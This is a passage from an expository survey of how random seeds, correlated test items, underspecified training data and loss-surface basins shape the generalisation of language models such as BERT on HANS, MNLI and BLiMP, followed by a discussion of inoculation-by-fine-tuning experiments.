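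More test items would not solve the problem. The category already has 5,000 pairs, and the random generation of pairs from the templates adds only about 0.6 points of uncertainty. Averaging over all the non-entailed HANS pairs helps somewhat, because the other two categories vary less between runs. The standard deviation of the average is between about 4 and 6 points, depending on how closely the three categories vary together. A comparison of single runs could then detect differences above 12 to 17 points.

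Reporting only the best run also inflates the result. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who trained ten ordinary copies of BERT and published the best result on the lexical overlap pairs would report about 46%, 18 points above the true average, without having improved anything.

### Repeating the pre-training

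All 100 copies of BERT shared one pre-training run. Pre-training also involves chance, because the network starts from random weights and reads its text in a random order. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if someone repeated pre-training too. Few researchers could afford to, and most published work on BERT relied on a few publicly available sets of weights.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pre-trained BERT 25 times and released all 25 models. They distinguish claims about one set of weights from claims about the procedure that produced it. Someone who plans to use a particular model needs only that model's results, and if those results agree across several datasets, that is evidence about what the model has learned. But a claim that BERT's design leads it to learn a phenomenon is about the procedure, and requires results from several runs.

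To see how much ordinary scores varied, Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times on each of eight language-understanding tasks, including MNLI, and averaged the five scores. They also tested the models on SQuAD. Google's original BERT fell within the range of the 25 on most tasks, but it did better than all of them at judging whether two questions mean the same thing and worse than all of them on SQuAD. Chance may not be the only reason for these differences, because the new models trained for longer and on a more recent copy of the text.

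These are ordinary test sets, on which the 100 fine-tuned copies had also been similar. For challenge sets, Sellam and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020), which found that repeated pre-training runs differed substantially on several stress tests, including HANS. So the variation is not limited to the one set of pre-trained weights that McCoy and colleagues used.

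Along with the models, Sellam and colleagues published the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method that accounts for chance in both the seeds and the test items. It draws 25 models at random from a set of 25, allowing repeats, and draws test items the same way. It then averages the drawn models' scores on the drawn items. Repeating this many times produces a spread of averages, which shows how much the result might have differed with other seeds and items.

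The method is most useful when a researcher can apply a change to the same pre-trained models that serve as the baseline. A model that starts with an advantage then tends to keep it in both conditions, and the advantage drops out of the difference. If the scores with and without the change have a correlation of *r* across seeds, the standard deviation of the average difference is

*s* × √(2 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*).

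With *s* = 12 and ten pairs of runs, a hypothetical correlation of 0.75 lowers the smallest reliable difference from about 10 points to about 5. Two different architectures cannot start from the same weights, so this reduction does not apply when comparing them. Sellam and colleagues recommend treating the correlation as zero in that case, which is cautious unless seeds that help one architecture somehow harm the other.

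### Do models with different seeds become more alike?

Unlike BERT, most later language models predict the next word. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released *PolyPythias*, a collection of fifty pre-training runs of such models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five runs of each size to follow how similar the models were during training. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities *p* and *q* that two models give to every possible next word *w*:

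divergence = sum over all *w* of *p*(*w*) × log(*p*(*w*) ÷ *q*(*w*))

The models predict tokens, which can be parts of words. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose that after "the keys" one model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. Both models prefer "are", so a test of subject-verb agreement would mark both as correct. The divergence therefore detects differences that accuracy does not.

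For the first 16 steps of training, the models gave nearly equal probabilities to all words. From then until about step 256, they became much more similar as they learned how frequent each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while they were beginning to use the context. After that they slowly became more similar again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. At every size, the models' predictions of the text improved throughout training, even while the models were diverging, so improvement alone does not imply that models are converging on the same solution.

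Models with different seeds also converged more on frequent words and on function words such as determiners and prepositions than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same pattern on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs for English grammar. The MultiBERTs also moved apart and then slowly together, although their saved versions start too late to show the earlier phases. All of these results are for English, and the main ones come from a sample of 4,662 tokens.

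Similar behaviour can also come from different internal arrangements. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested how well models' internal representations of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. They also looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that connected "lamb" to the word before it. Across runs of the smallest PolyPythias model, the ability developed along much the same course, but the important heads were in different layers. An explanation of how one copy works may therefore not apply to another, even if the two agree on a test. The smallest model was weak at this task, however, so the result may not apply to stronger ones.

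### Seeds and tests of grammar

Two papers from 2026 trained models from scratch with three seeds and tested them on minimal pairs. One found little disagreement between seeds. In the other, whether a change to the training seemed to help depended on the seed.

Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, created 96 artificial languages that differed in word order, case marking and other features. They trained three small models on each and tested them on 34 grammatical phenomena, with 100 minimal pairs per phenomenon. To compare the seeds, they converted each accuracy *a*, in per cent, to a score that is almost exactly

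log(1 + *e*^((*a* − 50) ÷ 5)) ÷ 10,

and took the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores. The median gap was 0.020, the mean was 0.061, and nine in ten gaps were no larger than 0.160. At accuracies well above 50%, one percentage point corresponds to 0.02 on this scale. The median gap is therefore about one point, and the 90th percentile about eight. The gaps tended to be larger for phenomena that the models found difficult.

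However, the conversion almost ignores differences below chance. The 100 copies of BERT that ranged from 5% to 55% on the lexical overlap pairs would have a gap of only 0.13, too small to be among the largest tenth of the gaps here. This matters because accuracy on certain phenomena fell below 20% in some of the artificial languages. Three runs also show less of the spread than 100 do. With a standard deviation of 12 points, three runs would typically span only about 20 points. The small gaps are good evidence of stability for the phenomena the models learned well, but much weaker evidence for the others. The test sentences also followed the same artificial grammar as the training text, whereas HANS was deliberately designed to differ from MNLI.

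Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, examined the effect of training a model on sequences of interleaved brackets for 500 steps before training it on ordinary text. Earlier work had suggested that matching brackets prepares a model for the nested structure of grammar. If so, the bracket training should raise scores on BLiMP.

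For one model size, 3 billion weights, and one mixture of training text, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds. Each seed changed the starting weights and the order of the text. These are the effects of the bracket exercise in percentage points, averaged over six saved versions from the second half of training:

| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, all phenomena | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
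| BLiMP, quantifiers | −8.7 | +3.9 | −0.3 |
| BLiMP, subject-verb agreement | −0.1 | −1.5 | +2.8 |
| Average of ten other benchmarks | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |

A researcher who ran only the first seed would have concluded that the exercise slightly harmed grammar, and one who ran only the third that it helped. The average effect on BLiMP is +0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.3 to +1.8 based on three seeds, so the results are compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect. For the ten other benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, science questions and commonsense reasoning, the interval is about 1.5 to 2.1 points, so three seeds are enough to establish a gain in this setting.

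Scores on individual phenomena varied more between runs than the BLiMP average did, as with the constructions in HANS. Showing that the bracket exercise improves subject-verb agreement in particular would therefore require more runs than showing that it improves the BLiMP average. Models of this size take a lot of compute to train, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had only one run for each of their other combinations of model size, training text and method.

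The choice of when to stop training adds a similar kind of chance. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the effect on BLiMP at the final step with the average over the six saved versions, for twelve combinations of model size and training text. In six of the twelve, one figure showed a gain and the other a loss. In the most striking case, a comparison of two 500-million-weight models, the exercise appeared to raise accuracy by 2.9 points at the final step but to lower it by 0.3 points on average over the six versions.

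## Why do equally accurate models generalise differently?

The 100 copies of BERT scored within 1.2 points of one another on MNLI but up to 50 points apart on the HANS pairs that rearrange the premise's words. One possible reason is that the HANS items are so alike that a small difference between runs changes many answers at once. Several rules, not all of them right, may also fit the training data equally well. Training may also turn small random differences at the start into lasting differences in the weights.

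### Test items that stand or fall together

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained eight NLI models with ten seeds each, including two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They tested them on SNLI, both halves of MNLI and twelve challenge sets. Scores on larger test sets are usually steadier, so they adjusted for size:

normalised deviation = (standard deviation on the dataset ÷ standard deviation on MNLI) × √(items in the dataset ÷ items in MNLI)

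The result should be near 1 if items vary independently and about as much as MNLI's. On SNLI-hard, the SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, it was between 0.7 and 2.5. On HANS it was between 6.6 and 18.5 for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and the larger RoBERTa reached 27.4 on a test of numerical reasoning. ESIM, an older model, had only 0.8 on HANS, but it got just 1% of the non-entailed pairs right in the original HANS experiment, and a model that nearly always fails has little room to vary.

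Zhou and colleagues explain the instability by splitting the variance in two. Give an item the value 1 in runs that answer it correctly and 0 in the others. A run's accuracy is the average of these values over the test's *n* items, so

variance of accuracy = (sum of the items' variances + sum of the covariances between items) ÷ *n*²

The covariance of two items is positive if the runs that get one right also tend to get the other right. The second sum counts each pair twice, once in each order.

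Take a test of 1,000 items, each of which half the runs answer correctly. Each item's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the items vary independently, the covariances are zero and the variance of accuracy is 250 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00025. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.016 or 1.6 points. Now suppose that any two items have a correlation of 0.3. Each covariance is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the sum has 999,000 of them:

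(250 + 999,000 × 0.075) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.075

The standard deviation is now about 27 points. With 100,000 items, the standard deviation would fall to 0.16 points for independent items but stay at 27 for correlated ones.

Weaker correlations are enough to produce the spread on HANS. The copies of BERT averaged 19% accuracy on the pairs that swap subject and object, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If all these pairs are equally hard, an average correlation of about 0.19 would produce that standard deviation.

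Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the variance for BERT. These are some of the results, with standard deviations in percentage points:

| Test set | Source of the items | Standard deviation | If items varied independently | Share of variance from covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | Crowd workers | 0.24 | 0.18 | 44% |
| SNLI-hard | Crowd workers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 44% |
| EQUATE, natural part | Real-world texts | 0.66 | 0.59 | 20% |
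| EQUATE, synthetic part | Rules | 3.47 | 0.31 | 99% |
| Numerical stress test | Rules | 3.76 | 0.33 | 99% |
| HANS, all categories | Templates | 1.51 | 0.10 | Over 99% |

The two parts of EQUATE, a collection of NLI items, are useful to compare because both concern quantities. The synthetic part has five times the standard deviation of the other, and covariance accounts for the difference. On HANS, items from the same template also tended to change together. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the two HANS items that have the highest covariance, but the example is weak evidence because HANS has about 450 million possible pairs, and with only ten runs many of them would match perfectly by chance.

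Differences in when training stopped do not explain the spread either. Zhou and colleagues chose the best saved version of each run by its score on 80% of a challenge set, then tested it on the other 20%. BERT's average score on HANS rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

They recommend more varied challenge sets, which would lower the covariance but would not make the runs themselves more alike. If runs follow different rules, results on the items in a test of one phenomenon should be correlated, because a run with the right rule gets them all right. Repetitive items only amplify a difference that already exists between runs.

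### Luck with the items or a real difference

A run can also score above average because it happens to get a few more items right on one test, without being any better on new items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how often this happens with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times with different seeds, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But when Jordan split the test pictures in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

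Jordan then proved a formula for the real variance, meaning the variance that would remain with an unlimited supply of test items of the same kind:

real variance = (variance of test accuracy − sum of the items' variances ÷ *n*²) × *n* ÷ (*n* − 1)

The bracketed part is Zhou and colleagues' covariance term, and the final factor is almost 1 when the test set is large. For the picture network, the standard deviation falls from 0.149 points on the test set to an estimated 0.033.

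By this formula, the BERT runs in the table have real standard deviations of about 0.16 points on MNLI and 1.51 on HANS. Ten runs allow only rough estimates, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance in the choice of HANS items. The runs would differ about as much on new sentences from the same templates, but the formula can't be used to predict how much they would differ on other kinds of sentence.

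Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, 1,000 times each, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. For the smaller size, the standard deviation fell from 0.80 points on the test set to 0.21 after the correction, so most of the apparent variation was luck. For the larger size, whose fine-tuning is unstable, it fell only from 2.24 to 2.08. Real differences also appeared when the test items differed from the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs had a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches, a difference Jordan could not explain.

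Error bars based only on the number of test items omit differences between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning a current language model. Its 1,000-item test implied a margin of 3.4 points either way, but retraining with new seeds produced variation roughly twice as large.

### Training data that fit more than one rule

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure then favours the model that generalises as intended.

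They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

*β* − 1 ÷ *D*.

Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not *β* and *D* separately. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 5 and *β* = 0.15 with *D* = 20 both imply growth of 0.1 per day. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 30% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by adjusting it gradually, much as one trains a neural network, and found that the forecast depended on the starting guess for *D*.

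Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one medical case of such a conflict, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous. A model had to rely on the marks to get the best score on these pictures, so every well-trained model should have that fault. When the problem is underspecification, a model can get the best score without the fault, and some models have it while others do not.

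All 100 copies of BERT failed on HANS's passive sentences, but their scores on subject-object swaps varied widely. BERT's pre-training may have made one wrong answer on the passives much easier to learn, so the shared failure does not necessarily mean that MNLI rewards that answer.

D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version on MNLI with 20 random seeds. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's matched half. Their rankings there and on HANS had a correlation of only 0.07, so the best model on MNLI would be expected to do little better on HANS than one chosen at random.

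Chance may also explain that low figure. The models' ranking on MNLI's matched half had a correlation of only 0.11 with their ranking on its mismatched half, although the two halves measure nearly the same thing. The models' scores are so close that much of the order on either half is probably luck.

Zhou and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 among SNLI and the two halves of MNLI, but these do not show that the best finished run on one dataset is the best on another. They compared saved versions from different points in the same run, and scores on all three datasets rise together as training proceeds. Even with this method, which tends to produce higher correlations, those between the standard datasets and challenge sets were low.

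The ranking of D'Amour and colleagues' models also mostly differed from one challenge set to another. Scores on HANS had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on tests of antonyms, negation, spelling errors, word overlap and other features. A lack of variation in scores cannot explain all of these low correlations, because scores varied much more on most of these tests than on MNLI. Correlations were higher between tests of the same weakness, reaching 0.8 for two sets of items with spelling errors from different genres. The models therefore could not be placed on a single scale from poor to good generalisation.

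### How the mix of sentences affects the rule

Nobody can easily list all the rules that fit MNLI. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used an artificial task with two known rules, based on the data from *Revisiting the Poverty of the Stimulus*. The model turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The correct rule, which they call hierarchical, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The training questions never distinguish the two, but the out-of-distribution test does:

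| Use | Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | The same |
| Test | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

The models also had to copy some statements unchanged. These statements could contain centre-embedded clauses, such as "who doesn't sing" in the second row, which interrupt the main clause. In right-branching statements, the extra clause comes at the end. A model that predicts centre-embedded sentences word by word has to keep track of which subject belongs to which verb, although copying them does not reveal which auxiliary to move.

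Qin and colleagues trained models with the same 50 seeds on each version of the data, and every model scored 100% on new questions of the kind seen in training. No model learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements, but the models strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. In a second task, which required subject-verb agreement, models likewise shifted from the nearest-noun rule to the correct rule as the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%.

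Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome depend on the seed. Some runs settled on a rule early and kept it, while in others the test score kept rising and falling. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy from one saved version of the model to the next. All stable runs ended at about 100% or 0% on the test, which means they applied one rule throughout. With certain mixtures, such as one with 10% right-branching statements, stable runs with different seeds ended at opposite extremes.

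How the models generalised depended on the variety of grammatical structures in the training data as well as the mix. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five distinct structures, the models memorised those structures and could not extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more it reliably led to the hierarchical rule.

These experiments show that data can determine how strongly a training procedure favours a rule. But they use small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, whereas BERT was pretrained on billions of words of ordinary English before it was fine-tuned on MNLI. The experiments also do not identify which sentences in MNLI, if any, make BERT's behaviour unstable.

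Training runs of a larger model can also fall into separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, using 80 different seeds, and trained each version on a mixture of news and questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% while another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every version scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times the size consistently reached that level with 10% questions.

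The versions near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so the two groups do not reflect different knowledge of the subjects. But the result shows why an average can mislead. If half the runs score 0% and half score 30%, the average is 15%, but no run scores close to that.

### Separate regions of the loss surface

When several rules fit the data, the course of training must determine which one a model learns. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) looks for signs of this in the weights of the same 100 copies of BERT.

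A model's loss measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, so lower is better. Every setting of the weights has a loss. If a model had only two weights, one could draw a landscape in which the weights are the map coordinates and the loss is the height. This landscape is called the loss surface, and training adjusts the weights to move downhill on it. BERT has about 110 million weights, so nobody can draw its surface, but researchers can measure the loss at chosen settings of the weights.

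A linear path between two models is the straight line between their positions. Each point on it is a new model whose weights are averages of the originals:

new weights = *α* × weights of model A + (1 − *α*) × weights of model B

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the new model changes from B into A. If the loss stays low throughout, the two models are in the same low-loss region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

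Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one. Suppose a model should return its input unchanged, and it multiplies the input by two weights, *u* and *v*. It works if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging these two settings makes both weights 0, so the model always returns 0.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies of BERT that did best on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Loss on MNLI stayed low along paths between models in the same group but rose along paths between models in different groups. They then sorted all 100 copies by the loss barriers between them, using only MNLI data. This produced one group of 88, which averaged 30.1% on the lexical overlap pairs, and another of 12, which averaged 9.6%. On MNLI, the groups averaged 84.4% and 83.9%.

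The smaller group behaved as if word order hardly mattered. The larger group was more sensitive to syntax but had not learned to infer correctly. Its accuracy was still below chance, at 30.1%, and its members tended to do worse where the constituent heuristic fails, a heuristic that requires a model to recognise grammatical units.

The published averages and standard deviations imply that the groups explain about 29% of the variance. The difference between their averages contributes 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5² ≈ 44 to a total variance of about 152. Nearly all the rest is variation within the larger group. Models near the boundary between the groups behaved more like the other group, so a model's exact position may explain more than its group membership does.

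More training would probably not have brought the groups together. Juneja and colleagues followed another set of BERT runs, trained to recognise questions with the same meaning. Runs near the boundary between the two groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those near the centre of either group moved further into it. However, these two groups scored 43.6 and 42.4 on the related challenge set, a much smaller difference than between the groups tested on HANS.

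### Does a barrier mean a different rule?

The toy program has a barrier between two settings that behave identically, so a barrier alone does not prove that two models follow different rules. Large networks have many equivalent settings, because some rearrangements of their parts leave the output unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for more kinds of rearrangement than earlier work and found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models.

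This objection is weaker against Juneja and colleagues because their models all started from the same pre-trained weights. They also searched for a rearrangement of the models' parts that would align them better and found none. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) conjectures, but does not prove, that models work differently if a barrier remains between them after accounting for equivalent settings.

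Juneja and colleagues also found a curved path between the two groups along which the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant, so the basins are connected. The smaller group was slightly worse on MNLI, so the groups might partly reflect general quality. They reply that the groups overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, and that models that do well on the constituent pairs tend to score lower on MNLI.

The pattern also depends on the model. Copies of RoBERTa had barriers of similar size but formed no clear groups, and they did better on HANS's lexical overlap pairs. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters (small sets of added weights) trained in English with adapters trained in other languages. There was a barrier between the English adapters and the others for mathematics, but not for NLI or question answering.

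Researchers can also compare two models through model stitching, which means feeding the output of one model's early layers into the later layers of the other. If the combined model still works, the second model can use what the first computed. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched together copies of BERT, using the ten that scored highest on the lexical overlap pairs and the ten that scored lowest, and measured the combined models' accuracy on MNLI.

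Joining the models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy, even when they came from different groups. Joining them after about three quarters of the layers reduced accuracy significantly if they came from different groups, but still barely reduced it if they came from the same group. Brown and colleagues concluded that the models build up similar information and diverge only near the end of the network.

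The late drop is better evidence than the successful stitches. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together models with very different biases, and even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also says that ordinary stitching can make models that rely on different cues look alike. The early layers of the BERT copies may therefore differ in ways that stitching cannot detect. The drop shows that the two groups' final layers are not interchangeable, but it does not show which rule either group follows.

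### How far the explanations are compatible

The test, the data and the training process can all contribute to the same spread of scores. Suppose that a share *q* of runs follow one rule and the rest follow another, and that the two rules have accuracies *a* and *b* on a test. Then

standard deviation between runs = |*a* − *b*| × √(*q* × (1 − *q*)).

The data and the training process determine *q*, and the test items determine the gap between *a* and *b*. Juneja and colleagues' smaller group makes up 12% of the runs, so √(*q*(1 − *q*)) is about 0.32. The groups are 0.5 points apart on MNLI and 20.5 on the lexical overlap pairs. The same split therefore produces a standard deviation of 0.16 points on MNLI and 6.7 on the lexical overlap pairs. The observed standard deviation on the lexical overlap pairs is 12 points, because real runs do not simply follow one of two rules.

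No single explanation is enough. The test cannot be the only cause, because Jordan's formula implies that the runs would also differ on new items. The data cannot be the only cause either, because runs on identical data in Qin and colleagues' experiments ended with opposite rules. But those experiments also show that chance in training has a limited role, because with suitable data nearly every seed led to the same rule.

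The training procedure can also reduce the influence of the starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the random starting weights in image networks. With a simple training method and small steps, this changed test accuracy by up to 26.5 points, although every network had fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. The range was 4.3 points with Adam, which adapts its step size, and zero with a well-tuned version of the simple method. However, these results are for ordinary test accuracy, and a procedure that removes differences in that measure may still leave differences on a challenge set.

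For BERT on HANS, the evidence for the three explanations is uneven. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of similar test items directly. The claim that MNLI leaves the rule open is based on variation between runs and analogy with artificial tasks. The evidence about basins is mostly correlational, but Juneja and colleagues tested one change to the training procedure. They trained BERT's new classifier layer alone before adjusting the other weights, so that every run began the main stage from a similar point. The separate groups largely disappeared, but the scores on HANS shifted only slightly. The classifier's random initialisation therefore helps to explain why the runs separated, but not why most of them did badly on HANS.

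## After training on the missing cases, has the model learned the phenomenon or the new dataset?

MNLI has few pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the premise's words but doesn't follow from the premise, which may be why BERT fails on HANS. Researchers can add such pairs to the training data and test BERT again. If its score rises, BERT may have learned the phenomenon, or it may have learned only how the new pairs are built.

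### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this experiment into a standard procedure. Inoculation means fine-tuning a model on a few examples from a challenge set it fails, to see whether the failure goes away. Liu and colleagues took a model trained on an ordinary dataset and measured its scores on that dataset and on the challenge set. They then continued training on up to 1,000 challenge examples, stopping when the score on the ordinary development items had not improved for five passes. Finally they repeated both tests on held-out items. They interpreted the possible results as follows:

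| After the extra training | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The challenge score rises to about the original level, and the original score holds | The original training data lacked such cases |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a more basic weakness |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because of an artifact in one of them |

All three results occurred. One challenge set adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which doesn't affect whether they follow from the premise. After training on 100 of these examples, the ESIM network had closed over 90% of the gap between its MNLI and challenge-set scores and kept its accuracy on MNLI. On a set with misspelled words, the extra training hardly helped, even for a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter.

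The third result occurred on Jia and Liang's altered SQuAD paragraphs. Training a question-answering model on 400 altered examples closed over 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by 7%. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model had probably learned to avoid the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa on questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its scores on altered items and lowered them on the original ones.

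ESIM also closed the whole gap on a set of numerical reasoning items after 100 examples, although its MNLI accuracy fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three rules answer most of the items:

| Rule, applied in this order | Answer | Items covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than" | Contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
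| The hypothesis contains one of these phrases | Neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only the premise contains one | Entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |

Together the rules get 6,233 of the 7,596 items right, or 82%, without comparing any numbers.

A model that closes the gap after training on the missing cases may still have learned only the new dataset, even if its score on the original dataset holds. ESIM could have recovered on the "and true is true" items by learning to ignore that phrase, which would not make it rely less on word overlap elsewhere. The test items are new, but they come from the same source as the examples the model has just learned from.

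### Changing one thing at a time

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, addressed this problem by making the training and test examples differ in controlled ways. A model that has learned a phenomenon should also handle it in longer sentences or with other words. The researchers applied this test to two phenomena.

The dative alternation is the choice between "lend Italy some land" and "lend some land to Italy". For a premise in the first form, Rozen and colleagues created two entailed hypotheses, one in the second form and one that leaves out Italy. They created a contradiction by leaving out the land, so that the allies in the premise now "lend Italy" itself. (One could argue for "neutral" here, since allies could in principle lend both.)

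The other phenomenon was a type of numerical reasoning. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years must have lasted more than 2, cannot have lasted less than 5, and may or may not have lasted 8.

To make the examples, they turned suitable premises from MNLI's training data into templates by replacing at least four parts of each with empty slots, keeping the words that mattered for the phenomenon. Crowd workers wrote six fillings for each slot, and combining these gave hundreds of premises per template. A program then generated the hypotheses, producing 91,000 dative pairs from 28 templates and 602,000 numerical pairs from 30.

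Rozen and colleagues also sorted the templates by complexity. Simple templates had fewer than 16 words, with the dative verb or the number near the top of the sentence's parse tree. Complex ones had more than 25 words, with the verb or number deep in the tree.

BERT fine-tuned on MNLI alone got 99.9% of the dative entailments right but only about 2% of the contradictions, because it nearly always predicted "entailment" when the words overlapped. On the numerical pairs, it got about half of the entailments and contradictions right and 2% of the neutral items.

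They first tried plain inoculation, using different templates for training and testing but the same mix of complexity and numbers. Accuracy on the dative contradictions rose to 90% with up to 4,000 examples, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about 2 points. The model needed about 10,000 examples to score well on numerical reasoning and 100,000 to score almost perfectly. MNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points, which could suggest a conflict between the datasets. Otherwise, the model's initial failures on both tasks seemed to come from gaps in MNLI's training data that more examples could fill.

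The controlled comparisons gave a different picture:

| Phenomenon | Difference between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dative alternation | Simple sentences in training, complex ones in the test | Worse than after training on complex sentences |
| Dative alternation | A new main verb | Little difference |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences of different complexity | At most 3.2 points' difference after 3,000 examples |
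| Numerical reasoning | Numbers from a different range | Below 70% after 20,000 examples |

BERT had learned something about the dative alternation that it could apply to new verbs. But what it learned depended on sentence structure, and it needed complex examples to do well on complex sentences. Training on complex sentences also worked well for simple ones, so testing only on simple sentences would not have revealed the limitation.

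To test whether BERT could generalize across number ranges, Rozen and colleagues trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and kept the same sentence templates in the test. BERT did well on new examples from that range, but its accuracy levelled off below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Results for 1,000 to 9,999 were much the same as for 200 to 299.

Even a score near 70% would be weak evidence that the model compared the numbers, because the wording alone rules out some labels. For example, if the premise gives an exact number and the hypothesis says "more than", the label can't be "neutral". Judging by the types of hypothesis in the dataset, a model that used only such phrases could score about 60%, assuming the three labels are equally common.

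This reverses the conclusion from plain inoculation, where a high score had suggested that BERT could learn numerical reasoning from enough examples. The training and test numbers in that experiment came from the same range. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the model has an inherent weakness and probably memorised pairs of numbers. The range from 30 to 49 allows only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would contain each pair about 50 times on average.

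Memorising pairs is a less convincing explanation for the nearly perfect score after 100,000 examples, because those examples used numbers from 2 to 999, which allow almost a million pairs. If the numbers covered that range fairly evenly, BERT must have learned something about their order. Testing that model on numbers above 999 would show whether what it learned extends beyond the range. The experiment with 30 to 49 therefore shows that BERT failed to extend a rule from a narrow range, but it doesn't show that more varied training would also fail.

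### Does practice on one construction help with others?

McCoy and colleagues found that training BERT on HANS examples helped it on other researchers' comparison sentences, but only on those about as long as the sentences in HANS. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) describes this earlier result and tests training on more varied examples made from MNLI's own sentences.

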